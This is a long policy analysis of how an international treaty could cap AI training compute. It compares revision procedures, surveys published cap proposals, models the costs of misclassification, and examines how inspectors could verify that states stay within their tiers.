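The parties adopted both that amendment and their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment did not take effect until August 1992, and then only for states that had ratified it. The parties have used adjustments repeatedly since, and in practice have always agreed on them by consensus.

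Some treaties put technical details in an annex that is easier to change than the main text. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the lists of controlled chemicals is approved if the executive council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. If any state objects, the proposal goes to the full conference. The first new entries, Novichok nerve agents, took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after they were proposed.

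This table compares the delays, including six months' notice for both Montreal procedures. The last two columns give the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability would fall during each delay.

| Route | Time taken | If methods improve 3 times a year | If 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, once adopted | 3 to 6 months | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| EU amendment of 2026 | under 8 months | 2 | 3 |
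| California, from recommendation to law | 12 months | 3 | 6 |
| Montreal adjustments of 1990 | 14 months | 3.6 | 8 |
| Chemical weapons lists, 2018 to 2020 | 20 months | 6 | 20 |
| Montreal amendment of 1990 | 31 months | 17 | 100 |

Ratification is too slow for a compute cap. Even an adjustment would come after methods had improved eightfold if the parties proposed it only once the problem appeared.

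The Montreal Protocol also separates the measure of each chemical's harm from the limits, and an AI treaty could make a similar separation. The Protocol gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which is how much harm a kilogram does compared with a standard chemical, and limits the weighted total. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the potentials or the limits. An AI treaty could define each tier by an ability, measured by a reference model's score, and use a conversion figure for how much compute currently produces that ability. Updating the figure would be a technical decision, while opening a tier would remain a political one that depends on certification.

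### Three designs on the same figures

Suppose the parties agree that nobody should build a model as capable as the best that 10²⁶ FLOP can produce on 1 January 2027, and they set the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods then cut the compute needed for that capability to a sixth each year, a developer will need only 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2027 and 4.6 × 10²³ by the end of 2029, when a fixed cap would be 216 times too high.

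The parties could instead write into the treaty a schedule that divides the cap by three each year, in monthly steps. Because that rate is half the true one, the cap would still be too high, by a factor that doubles each year. Or they could let a technical body reset the cap every January, using data from the previous July. The table shows how many times too high each cap would be at the end of the year.

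| Design | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| Automatic schedule, 3 times a year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Technical body, reset each January | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Schedule that the body corrects each January | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The schedule does better than the technical body for the first three years, even though it assumes the wrong rate. The body sets its number once a year using data that is already six months old, and that data is 18 months old by the end of the year. But the schedule's error keeps growing and reaches 16 by the end of 2030. Combining the two works best because the cap falls throughout the year and the body only has to correct the difference between the assumed rate and the real one.

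A schedule can also be too strict. If the treaty assumed sixfold progress a year and methods improved only threefold a year, the cap would be an eighth of the right level after three years and would block harmless models. The technical body would then raise the cap, and few governments would resist.

The body could measure progress each year by looking for the smallest training run that produced a model as good as the reference model. It would need developers' compute records, a stable set of tests and full-time staff. The EU's scientific panel is a poor example to follow for that workload, since it held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

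No revision procedure can keep a compute cap working forever. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, a cap that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall to 10²³ in under four years. The EU's lower threshold is already 10²³ FLOP and covers hundreds of models, so inspectors enforcing a cap at that level would have to watch far more developers and much smaller data centres. A falling cap allows a few years to develop better tests and safeguards.

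### Why states resist a cap that falls

Unlike raising a cap, lowering it takes away something a party may be planning to use. Suppose one party plans to train a model called Heron, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another plans to train Egret, at 1.08 × 10²⁵. Both are legal when the treaty begins. A year later, the cap falls to 1.7 × 10²⁵ and only Egret remains legal, so the first party loses a project and the second gains on its rival. The first will suspect that the technical body was helping the second, however good the body's figures are.

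Uneven knowledge makes this worse. The conversion figure is based on the best known methods, so a state whose laboratories are a year behind gets a cap set for methods it doesn't have. If progress is sixfold a year, its largest legal model would be only as capable as one the leader could train with a sixth of the compute. Leading states have a different reason to obstruct the body, because revealing a better method would lower the cap for them too. They would rather keep the method secret, which would make the measured rate of progress too low.

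Governments also worry about handing lawmaking to an international body. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to treat a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties as enforceable American law, partly because doing so would have raised constitutional doubts about delegation. The parties to an AI treaty would therefore do better to ratify the schedule at the start, along with limits on the body's discretion. For example, the body might set the threshold's yearly fall between twofold and tenfold, while anything outside that range would require a vote of the parties.

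The cap should fall on schedule unless a qualified majority votes to stop it. A state that wants a larger model would then have to persuade others, whereas if each reduction needed a fresh vote, it would only have to block that vote. The EU's delegated acts work in a similar way, since they take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Votes weighted by computing power would probably give the United States a veto, because it has most of the world's AI chips. Requiring separate majorities among states with and without large AI industries would prevent that, but the United States might not sign.

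A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it, can make delegation easier to accept. The parties could give the technical body its powers for three years and then decide whether to continue. But the clause should never apply to the cap itself, because the most reckless party could then remove the limit by refusing to renew it. It should apply to permissions, so that a certificate for a higher tier lapses after a fixed period and the lower cap returns unless the parties approve the tier again.

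The treaty also needs a rule for when the technical work is late. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, and later extended the deadline to August. The first standard came out in October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties that relied on the standards. If a treaty body misses its January deadline, the schedule should keep running at the last agreed rate, so that no government is allowed a larger model because it delayed the experts.

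## Proposals that turn thresholds into international caps

Researchers began drafting treaties to cap AI development in 2023, the year thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP entered the domestic debate. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing some principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed the early proposals, report its limit as 10²¹ FLOP, which is a ten-thousandth of the EU's main threshold.

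Other early drafts started at 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, and some had several tiers. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban everyone from going above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Under those limits, only the joint laboratory could legally have built Egret and Heron, which falls just under the upper limit. Nobody could legally have built Osprey, at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

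### A ban with an approval band below it

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from 10²² FLOP upwards. It would also cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their developers had published the parameters. The cap on further training could still stop large efforts to improve those models, which a treaty can't recall.

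Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and would rather cap models' capabilities if those could be predicted. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it is below the level at which they expected models built with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and because it leaves a buffer against better methods. It is also slightly below the compute used to train near-leading models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). They chose 10²² FLOP because 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach it, so a hobbyist won't cross it by accident.

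Much of that buffer may already be gone. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 will achieve what took 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, more than DeepSeek-V3 used. If it improves sixfold a year, the same run will achieve what took about 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft would slow these gains by banning research into more efficient training, a step that Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea.

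For a training run in the approval band, a developer would submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute needed. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. During the run, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. The same body could exempt safe uses such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

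The head of the technical body could change the thresholds at once if waiting would be dangerous. That is faster than any route in the EU, California or the Montreal Protocol, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If better methods made a lower cap necessary, either government could restore the old one by withholding approval. The draft would be safer if emergency reductions stayed in force until both governments agreed to reverse them.

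Besides the progress on alignment already described, Scher and colleagues suggest strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring as conditions for opening the top tier, which wouldn't open to one developer at a time. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The treaty could come into force in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

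### Caps enforced by the chips

In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates development that governments must prohibit from development they must manage. Runaway progress to superintelligence belongs in the first group and needs an international rule, because a developer can escape a local ban by moving. Individual countries can manage most other development.

Aguirre's caps are 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running one. The training cap is a thousand times higher than the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and almost five times Osprey's training compute. The cap on running speed equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US state laws have a similar cap. It fills a gap in training thresholds, which don't count the extra thinking time that can make a finished model more capable.

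Much of the enforcement could be built into the chips. Aguirre describes hardware that blocks connections to unapproved chips, or that performs a licensed amount of computation and then stops until it receives a new licence. Suppose Heron's developer got its 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 24 equal licences. Ten thousand chips at 40 per cent utilisation would use up each licence in about three days, so the authority could withhold the next one and halt the run within three days of seeing a problem. Under most domestic rules, by contrast, a developer gives notice once and can then train to the end.

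### Permission through audits

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would make development above a compute threshold conditional on audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

Inspectors could check security and governance before training begins, when there is no model to test. The model audit could start with smaller models from the same developer and continue during the training run.

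Giving the institutes the power to pause a run is still weaker than requiring developers to obtain a certificate, because a run that needs no approval can continue when the evidence is unclear. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views on the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would persuade any policymaker that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. A tiered cap needs developers to provide that evidence before they get permission, but Righetti's kind of test would be useful for closing a tier that had turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

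### A ceiling that two countries raise together

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, has no FLOP threshold. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The stages below combine accounts from *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and Astral Codex Ten.

| Stage | Limit | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|
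| Start of the agreement | No new training runs | Agreed rules on openness, after long negotiations |
| Early 2030s | A capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate | Progress that doesn't compromise safety |
| Mid-2030s | About the level of the most gifted humans | Confidence that AI is fully aligned |
| Around 2040 | Superintelligence | – |

The scenario includes last dates, but Astral Codex Ten would give the researchers and their AI systems until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure.

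When training resumes, companies have to publish their methods and give outsiders access to their models, though not to the parameters, so each country can see what the other is building and object. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, criticizes the plan for not specifying how the countries would settle an objection. In the scenario's own example, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it because a model could then pick up abilities that nobody had tested. Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China gives in.

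One of the scenario's writers replied that openness followed by case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose something better. That is true, but a treaty needs at least a rule for what happens while the presidents argue. A certification cap would forbid the new method until the certifying body approved it, whereas the scenario appears to allow it until the dispute is settled.

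### Domestic limits that could extend abroad

Plan A puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation. A month after publishing it, several of the same people reconsidered that order in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that the United States could begin alone and bring in other countries as early as possible. American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

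They offer four options, from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. Pause all improvement of the leading models, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on customers and 25 per cent on safety research.
3. Let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
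4. Cap the risk itself, as judged by independent assessors.

The second option leaves 5 per cent for everything else, including making models more capable. Auditors would also not have to decide which research is really about safety. Instead, a company would have to publish all the code and results from its safety share, with few exceptions, and few companies would publish work that helped their rivals build stronger models. The government would measure capabilities on an index and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow.

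Lifland and colleagues consider a well-run risk cap the best of the four, because it rewards any method that makes a model safer, including one that needs ten times the compute. Their example is a limit of 1 per cent existential risk a month. This is looser than it sounds, because a company that stayed exactly at the limit would run a risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or 11 per cent, over a year and 45 per cent over five years. Nobody can measure such risks to within a percentage point. Lifland and colleagues accept that the judgement is subjective, which makes this option the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

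They see all four as promising for an international agreement, with some changes. The 70 per cent rule is an obvious one to change, since a military laboratory has no customers. Governments would also find it harder to accept publishing safety research if the code revealed how they protect their own systems. The nine-month rule would carry over more easily, because every developer has a newest model, whether or not it sells anything.

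IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests linking the domestic and international stages through the US government's AI dialogue with China. It recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of checking compliance. The two governments could do both before either agreed to a limit.

### Amodei's outline for a law

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a similar progression, from commitments by single companies to coordination among democracies and then with authoritarian governments. The November essay outlines legislation for the middle step, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the leading models.

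Two of these would amount to a cap. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes a government agency that could block a company from training or releasing a model, even without an imminent danger. A model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security could not proceed. In September Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capability research, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward safety work as well as slowing development. The thresholds would be harder to apply before training, when the agency would have only forecasts of what the model could do.

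Under the speed limit, a company that trains a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes partly to pressure from investors to keep up with rivals. Staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

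This is the same rule as Lifland and colleagues' third option, but with a shorter wait. Suppose a company's current model takes 120 days to develop its successor, the successor takes 30 days to develop the next model, and that model takes 10 days to develop the one after it. The table shows how long the three steps take if each model has to wait before it starts developing the next.

| Wait before each step | Total time |
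|---|---|
| None | 160 days |
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 202 days |
| 60 days | 340 days |
| 90 days | 430 days |
| Nine months | about 970 days |

A 14-day wait adds little to the first step, which takes 120 days, but more than doubles the third, from 10 days to 24. The wait therefore works best against the sudden acceleration it is meant to prevent. The table overstates the delay somewhat, since a company can keep working with its older models while the new one waits.

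A treaty would have to define when a new model exists, because a developer that improved one model a little every week could otherwise say that it had never finished a new one. The waiting period should start again whenever a model's score on an agreed index has risen by a set number of points.

Amodei gives three reasons for preferring this approach over a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and it is possible to build AI safely (Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise). The first is a good argument against one country pausing alone but a poor one against a verified treaty that also binds China. Scher and colleagues mainly disagree with the third. They think nobody knows how to align superintelligence and that a pause may have to last decades.

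In the September essay, Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can, he argues, so an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. That reasoning also supports a pause of a year or two, unless researchers need each new model to learn how to make the next one safe.

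### What the proposals borrow and what they add

| Proposal | Limit | Borrowed from domestic rules | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Approval from 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Compute thresholds; notice before training | Two rival governments approve each run; a list of permitted methods |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ FLOP/s for use | Compute thresholds | A limit on running speed; chips that need repeated licences |
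| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a compute threshold | Compute as a first filter; independent audits | An international network that can pause development |
| Plan A | A rising capability ceiling | Capability thresholds; safety cases | Rivals raise the ceiling together and publish their methods |
| Lifland and colleagues | Shares of compute, age of models or a level of risk | Outside auditors; published safety information | A minimum share of compute for customers and safety |
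| Amodei | Capability thresholds and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Company thresholds; risk assessments | A power to stop training; a wait before AI helps build AI |

The proposals mostly borrow ways of measuring and reporting from domestic laws. Their requirements to get permission are almost always new, because the domestic laws now in force seldom include them. Scher and colleagues also adapt the EU's use of a legal presumption. They would presume that any unauthorised development above their limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser wouldn't have to prove what the developer intended.

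### The cost of a wrong classification

Mistakes are much more serious under a cap than under a disclosure law, so a threshold that works well for one can be badly wrong for the other, even if everyone agrees about the models.

Suppose developers plan to train 100 models, of which nine would be dangerous:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 59 | 1 |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 27 | 3 |
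| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 5 | 5 |

Under the disclosure law, each harmless model above the threshold costs $1 million in paperwork, and each dangerous one below it costs $20 million in lost chances to respond early. Under the cap, stopping a harmless model costs $500 million. The cost of permitting a dangerous one is disputed, so the next table uses both $2 billion (a bad cyberattack) and $100 billion (a catastrophe).

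| Threshold (FLOP) | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed | Disclosure law | Cap, $2 billion per miss | Cap, $100 billion per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 of 91 | 0 of 9 | $91 million | $45.5 billion | **$45.5 billion** |
| 10²⁵ | 32 of 91 (35%) | 1 of 9 (11%) | **$52 million** | $18 billion | $116 billion |
| 10²⁶ | 5 of 91 (5%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | $85 million | **$10.5 billion** | $402.5 billion |

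The best threshold, in bold, differs in each case because it depends on how many times worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to catch a harmless one. The middle band has nine harmless models for every dangerous one, so it is worth covering only if a miss is more than nine times as bad. For the lowest band, a miss must be more than 59 times as bad. A miss is 20 times as bad under the disclosure law, 4 times as bad under the cap with less harmful misses, and 200 times as bad under the cap with catastrophic ones.

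Two governments could therefore accept the same evidence and still want caps that differ by a factor of a hundred, if they disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be. More test data wouldn't settle that disagreement, and it probably explains much of the spread among the proposals. Scher and colleagues think a mistake would risk human extinction, so they consider it worth blocking almost any number of harmless models to prevent one.

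Certification lets the parties set a stricter cap, because most harmless models above it are still allowed. Suppose the certifying body examines every model above the cap, wrongly refusing 20 per cent of the harmless ones and wrongly passing 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. If a miss costs $2 billion, the best cap falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the total cost falls from $10.5 billion to $6.8 billion.

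If a miss costs $100 billion, the same certificates cause a net loss. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, they save $36 billion by letting harmless models through, but an average of 0.9 dangerous models also pass, which costs $90 billion. A complete ban is cheaper until the body can cut its error rate for dangerous models to about 4 per cent. The choice between a ban and a cap that opens in steps depends heavily on how good the tests are. The parties could write a maximum error rate into the treaty as a condition for issuing any certificates.

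### Whose lead a cap protects

A cap near today's frontier is unequal even if the number is the same for every country. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing models, so a country that has already trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP could keep it, while a country that hasn't could never train one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divides five recognised nuclear powers from everyone else, and India has always refused to join it for that reason. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States and Britain in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but resented the limit and announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

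Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among their plan's drawbacks, since the United States would give up the chance to extend it. The plan would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join, and deny them large numbers of AI chips if they don't. China and the United States would have the same veto, while most other countries would have no vote on the thresholds.

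A proposed limit draws more suspicion when it comes from the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but points out that Amodei's company was ahead when it called for everyone to slow down. Amodei also wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. The Chinese government could reasonably see these policies as a single plan to keep China behind, even though an American company might see them as separate.

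Plan A is meant to address the objection by letting others catch up. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies in several countries would reach comparable capabilities. Countries other than the United States and China would have little say in the rules, but would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth AI creates.

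Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this only moves the problem, because the terms that would attract China, access to American methods and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that protected the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would feel any need to sign, because it is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. The Plan A writer who replied conceded that China's strong position would weaken its reasons to join, but said it would strengthen America's, since whichever country expects to fall behind has more to gain from a limit.

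Two countries with the same best model would still be unequal if one had more chips. A country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies of the model, and so do far more research, business or cyber defence. A treaty that promised parity would have to deal with the number of chips as well as the size of models.

Letting each country train its own model up to the leaders' level would be the most equal arrangement, but it would multiply the number of potentially dangerous models. Sharing access to existing models carries less risk, provided the countries receiving access can rely on it. They would have little reason to trust an online service that an American company could switch off during a dispute. A data centre on their own soil is better, unless its chips need a new licence from Washington every three days. The licences would have to come from a body in which those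 countries had a vote, and access should begin the day they accept the cap.

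## Checking that a state has stayed within its tier

Countries that accept a cap will want to know that the others are keeping to it. Domestic regulators have an easier problem because they start from what the developer tells them. Rules in the EU, the United States and China all rely on self-reporting, which is no substitute for outside checks, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

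### When the developer is a government

Domestic rules work because a company reports its own training runs, wants to sell its models, and must hand over records when a regulator or court demands them. Suppose a defence ministry trains Osprey. The ministry can still file a report, but nobody above it can punish a false one. It has no customers, so a threat to keep Osprey off the market means nothing. Its records are secret by law, and its own country's courts are unlikely to open them to a foreign inspector. (The EU's AI Act avoids the difficulty by leaving purely military systems out.)

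A government may also help its companies cheat. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore assumes that a state and all its companies act together. Under that assumption, a verifier can't rely on intermediaries such as cloud providers, as a domestic regulator can. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could probably spot a customer who splits up a training run to avoid a threshold, but this helps only if the providers are willing to report it.

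Some leverage remains because anyone training a large model needs chips, electricity and many people, and a state that wants to inspect its rivals has to let them inspect it in return.

### Four things to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, still begin with declarations, because a declaration gives inspectors something to test. Suppose a state declares that it trained Egret on 10,000 chips with 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in a tier that ends at 10²⁶. The inspectors have to establish that:

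1. the chips really did the training that the state declared;
2. Egret meets the rules of its tier;
3. the declared data centres did no other large job;
4. the state has no undeclared data centres, or scattered chips that add up to one.

A state that cheats will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 40 per cent of the time, the state will hide a data centre, and its risk of discovery will be 40 per cent. Domestic regulators put most of their effort into checking whether declared models meet the rules, which does little to detect hidden ones.

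### Registers, inspections and records

Inspectors searching for hidden data centres should start at the chip factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, so inspectors could count chips as they leave the production line and register an owner and a location for each. They would then pick registered chips at random and ask to see them. If 1 per cent of a million chips had gone missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 0.1 per cent were missing, they would need to sample about 3,000.

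Chips sold before the register began are harder to trace. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that a chip's maker can no longer see how the chip is used once it is sold, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the chip's own counters.

Inspectors would also visit declared sites to count the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear plants during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres and adding cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Satellite images and electricity records can point to undeclared sites, but a government can make these harder to find by building underground or spreading its chips over many small buildings.

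Inspectors need to know what a state's chips are doing as well as where they are. They can check this by comparing the hours the chips ran with the hours the declared jobs needed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation, Egret takes 7.5 million chip-hours. If power meters show that the chips ran for 9 million, the state has to explain the other 1.5 million, which would be enough to train a second model of about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

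Inspectors would again have to guess the utilisation. If the state's engineers secretly reached 50 per cent, Egret took only 6 million chip-hours, and they could use the 1.5 million they saved for something else without creating a visible discrepancy. Inspectors could assume 50 per cent to be safe, but then an honest state that managed only 40 per cent would appear to be hiding 1.5 million chip-hours.

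An outside audit can test whether the declared training happened. Developers regularly save copies of the model during training. Auditors pick a few of these copies at random, repeat the training from each one on computers they trust, and check whether they arrive at the next saved copy. A developer might forge records to pass this test, so auditors also need ways to recognise code and data made to deceive them.

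### How a company would account for its compute

Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on capability research depends on audited accounts of how companies use their compute, which the AI Futures Project calls verified compute allocation disclosures. For every job on its chips, a company records the chip type, the hours used and who started the job. For a research job, it also records the code, the data and any AI agents the job launched. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much capacity was idle.

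Staff and AI systems then sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. Research that improves both capability and safety counts as capability research. About every two weeks, the company publishes each group's share, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects classified as not adding capability.

The company has to choose the 30 projects at random, in proportion to their compute. If 6 per cent of the compute in that group really went to capability research, the sample would have an 84 per cent chance of including at least one such project. Readers would notice it only if the company described the project honestly.

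Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures in documents that carry liability for false statements, first in the safety framework that California requires and later in their financial reports. They expect this liability to make chief executives and boards check their staff's numbers carefully. Officials running a secret military project would face no such liability.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI development short of switching off the chips depends on verified accounts of how compute is used. For example, Amodei's proposed wait before a new model may help build the next one achieves nothing if the company can run the new model on chips the auditors don't know about. Auditors therefore have to check both how the company uses its known compute and whether it has any more.

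Larsen and Dean consider the basic version too weak once companies are under pressure to cheat. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal, so the 6 per cent is better read as a design target than a measured result.

### What a 6 per cent error can hide

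An error of this size would be tolerable in a company's disclosure. A company that reports spending 20 per cent of its compute on capability research might be spending 26 per cent, which is still far less than in Larsen and Dean's example without a limit. Its research would go slightly faster than allowed. The same error would matter more under a cap on training compute, because the cap limits a total and hidden compute adds up until someone finds it.

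Suppose a state has a million chips and 6 per cent of them, or 60,000, escape correct classification. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the state achieves 40 per cent utilisation:

hidden speed = 60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP = 10²⁶ / (2.4 × 10¹⁹) = 4.2 million seconds, or about 48 days

The table gives the time a hidden run would take to reach three possible caps.

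| Share of chips hidden | Number of chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60,000 | 12 hours | 5 days | 48 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |

This calculation treats the 6 per cent as a share of all the state's chips. It also assumes that the state can use all the misclassified chips for a single run, that they are connected well enough to reach 40 per cent utilisation, and that they go undetected for the whole 48 days. Honest mistakes would be scattered over thousands of unrelated jobs and partly cancel out. The example is therefore a worst case, but a cheating state would try to bring it about. A million chips is a modest number for a state, since OpenAI alone had more than that in 2025.

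To make a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP take at least a year, inspectors would have to keep the error in their compute estimates below 0.8 per cent for a state with a million chips, and below 0.08 per cent for a state with ten million. A treaty that allowed a fixed percentage error would become looser as states bought more chips, so the parties should set the tolerance in FLOP. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists the level of certainty inspectors need among the political choices in designing such a system.

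Repeated audits make hiding harder. A 48-day run would last through at least three fortnightly reports. If each audit had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing it, the overall chance would be 66 per cent. Under Cankaya's rule, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At 66 per cent, that loss would have to be about one and a half times the expected gain. The audits may not deter a state that expects a decisive military lead, and they are not independent if the same trick defeats all of them.

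### Several layers, at different stages of readiness

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification to address these weaknesses. Each layer is a set of methods that could establish all four claims by itself if it worked fully. If three layers each missed a violation half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it one time in eight.

The table covers the six layers and the registers, inspections and accounts described above. The assessments draw on Baker and colleagues' 2025 findings and on later work.

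| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Could start from factory and sales records | Chips already sold |
| Site inspections and satellite images | Nuclear inspectors use similar methods | Underground or scattered sites |
| Compute accounts with an outside audit | Detailed proposal; companies already keep many of the logs | Errors too large for a cap |
| Security features inside chips | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Distrust of the chips' makers |
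| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Designs and early experiments | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors | Ordinary meters exist; methods for turning readings into FLOP are incomplete | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | People who lie well |
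| National intelligence | In use | Other countries can't check the findings |

Security features inside the chips would show most clearly what the chips do, but a flaw in the hardware is usually impossible to repair, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are easier to add and inspect, although a precise system might need one for every chip. In 2026, IFP was still recommending that the United States build a first fully verifiable data centre and set up research programmes on verification.

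The methods that rely on people are the most ready, and they work better when AI projects are large. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If AI took over most of the work and only 30 people remained, it would fall to 26 per cent. A state could also reduce the chance by choosing loyal people and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant staff regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant.

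More checks also produce more false alarms. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of computing jobs a day, so even one false alarm per million jobs would mean several a day. The treaty would soon collapse if inspectors treated every alarm as cheating, but they could miss real cheating if they dismissed them all as faults. The parties would need a trial period to learn what ordinary faults look like.

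### Why capability tiers expose more secrets

Inspectors can check a compute tier largely without examining the model, using chips, power and time. Even this is sensitive, because a list of data centres could be used to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

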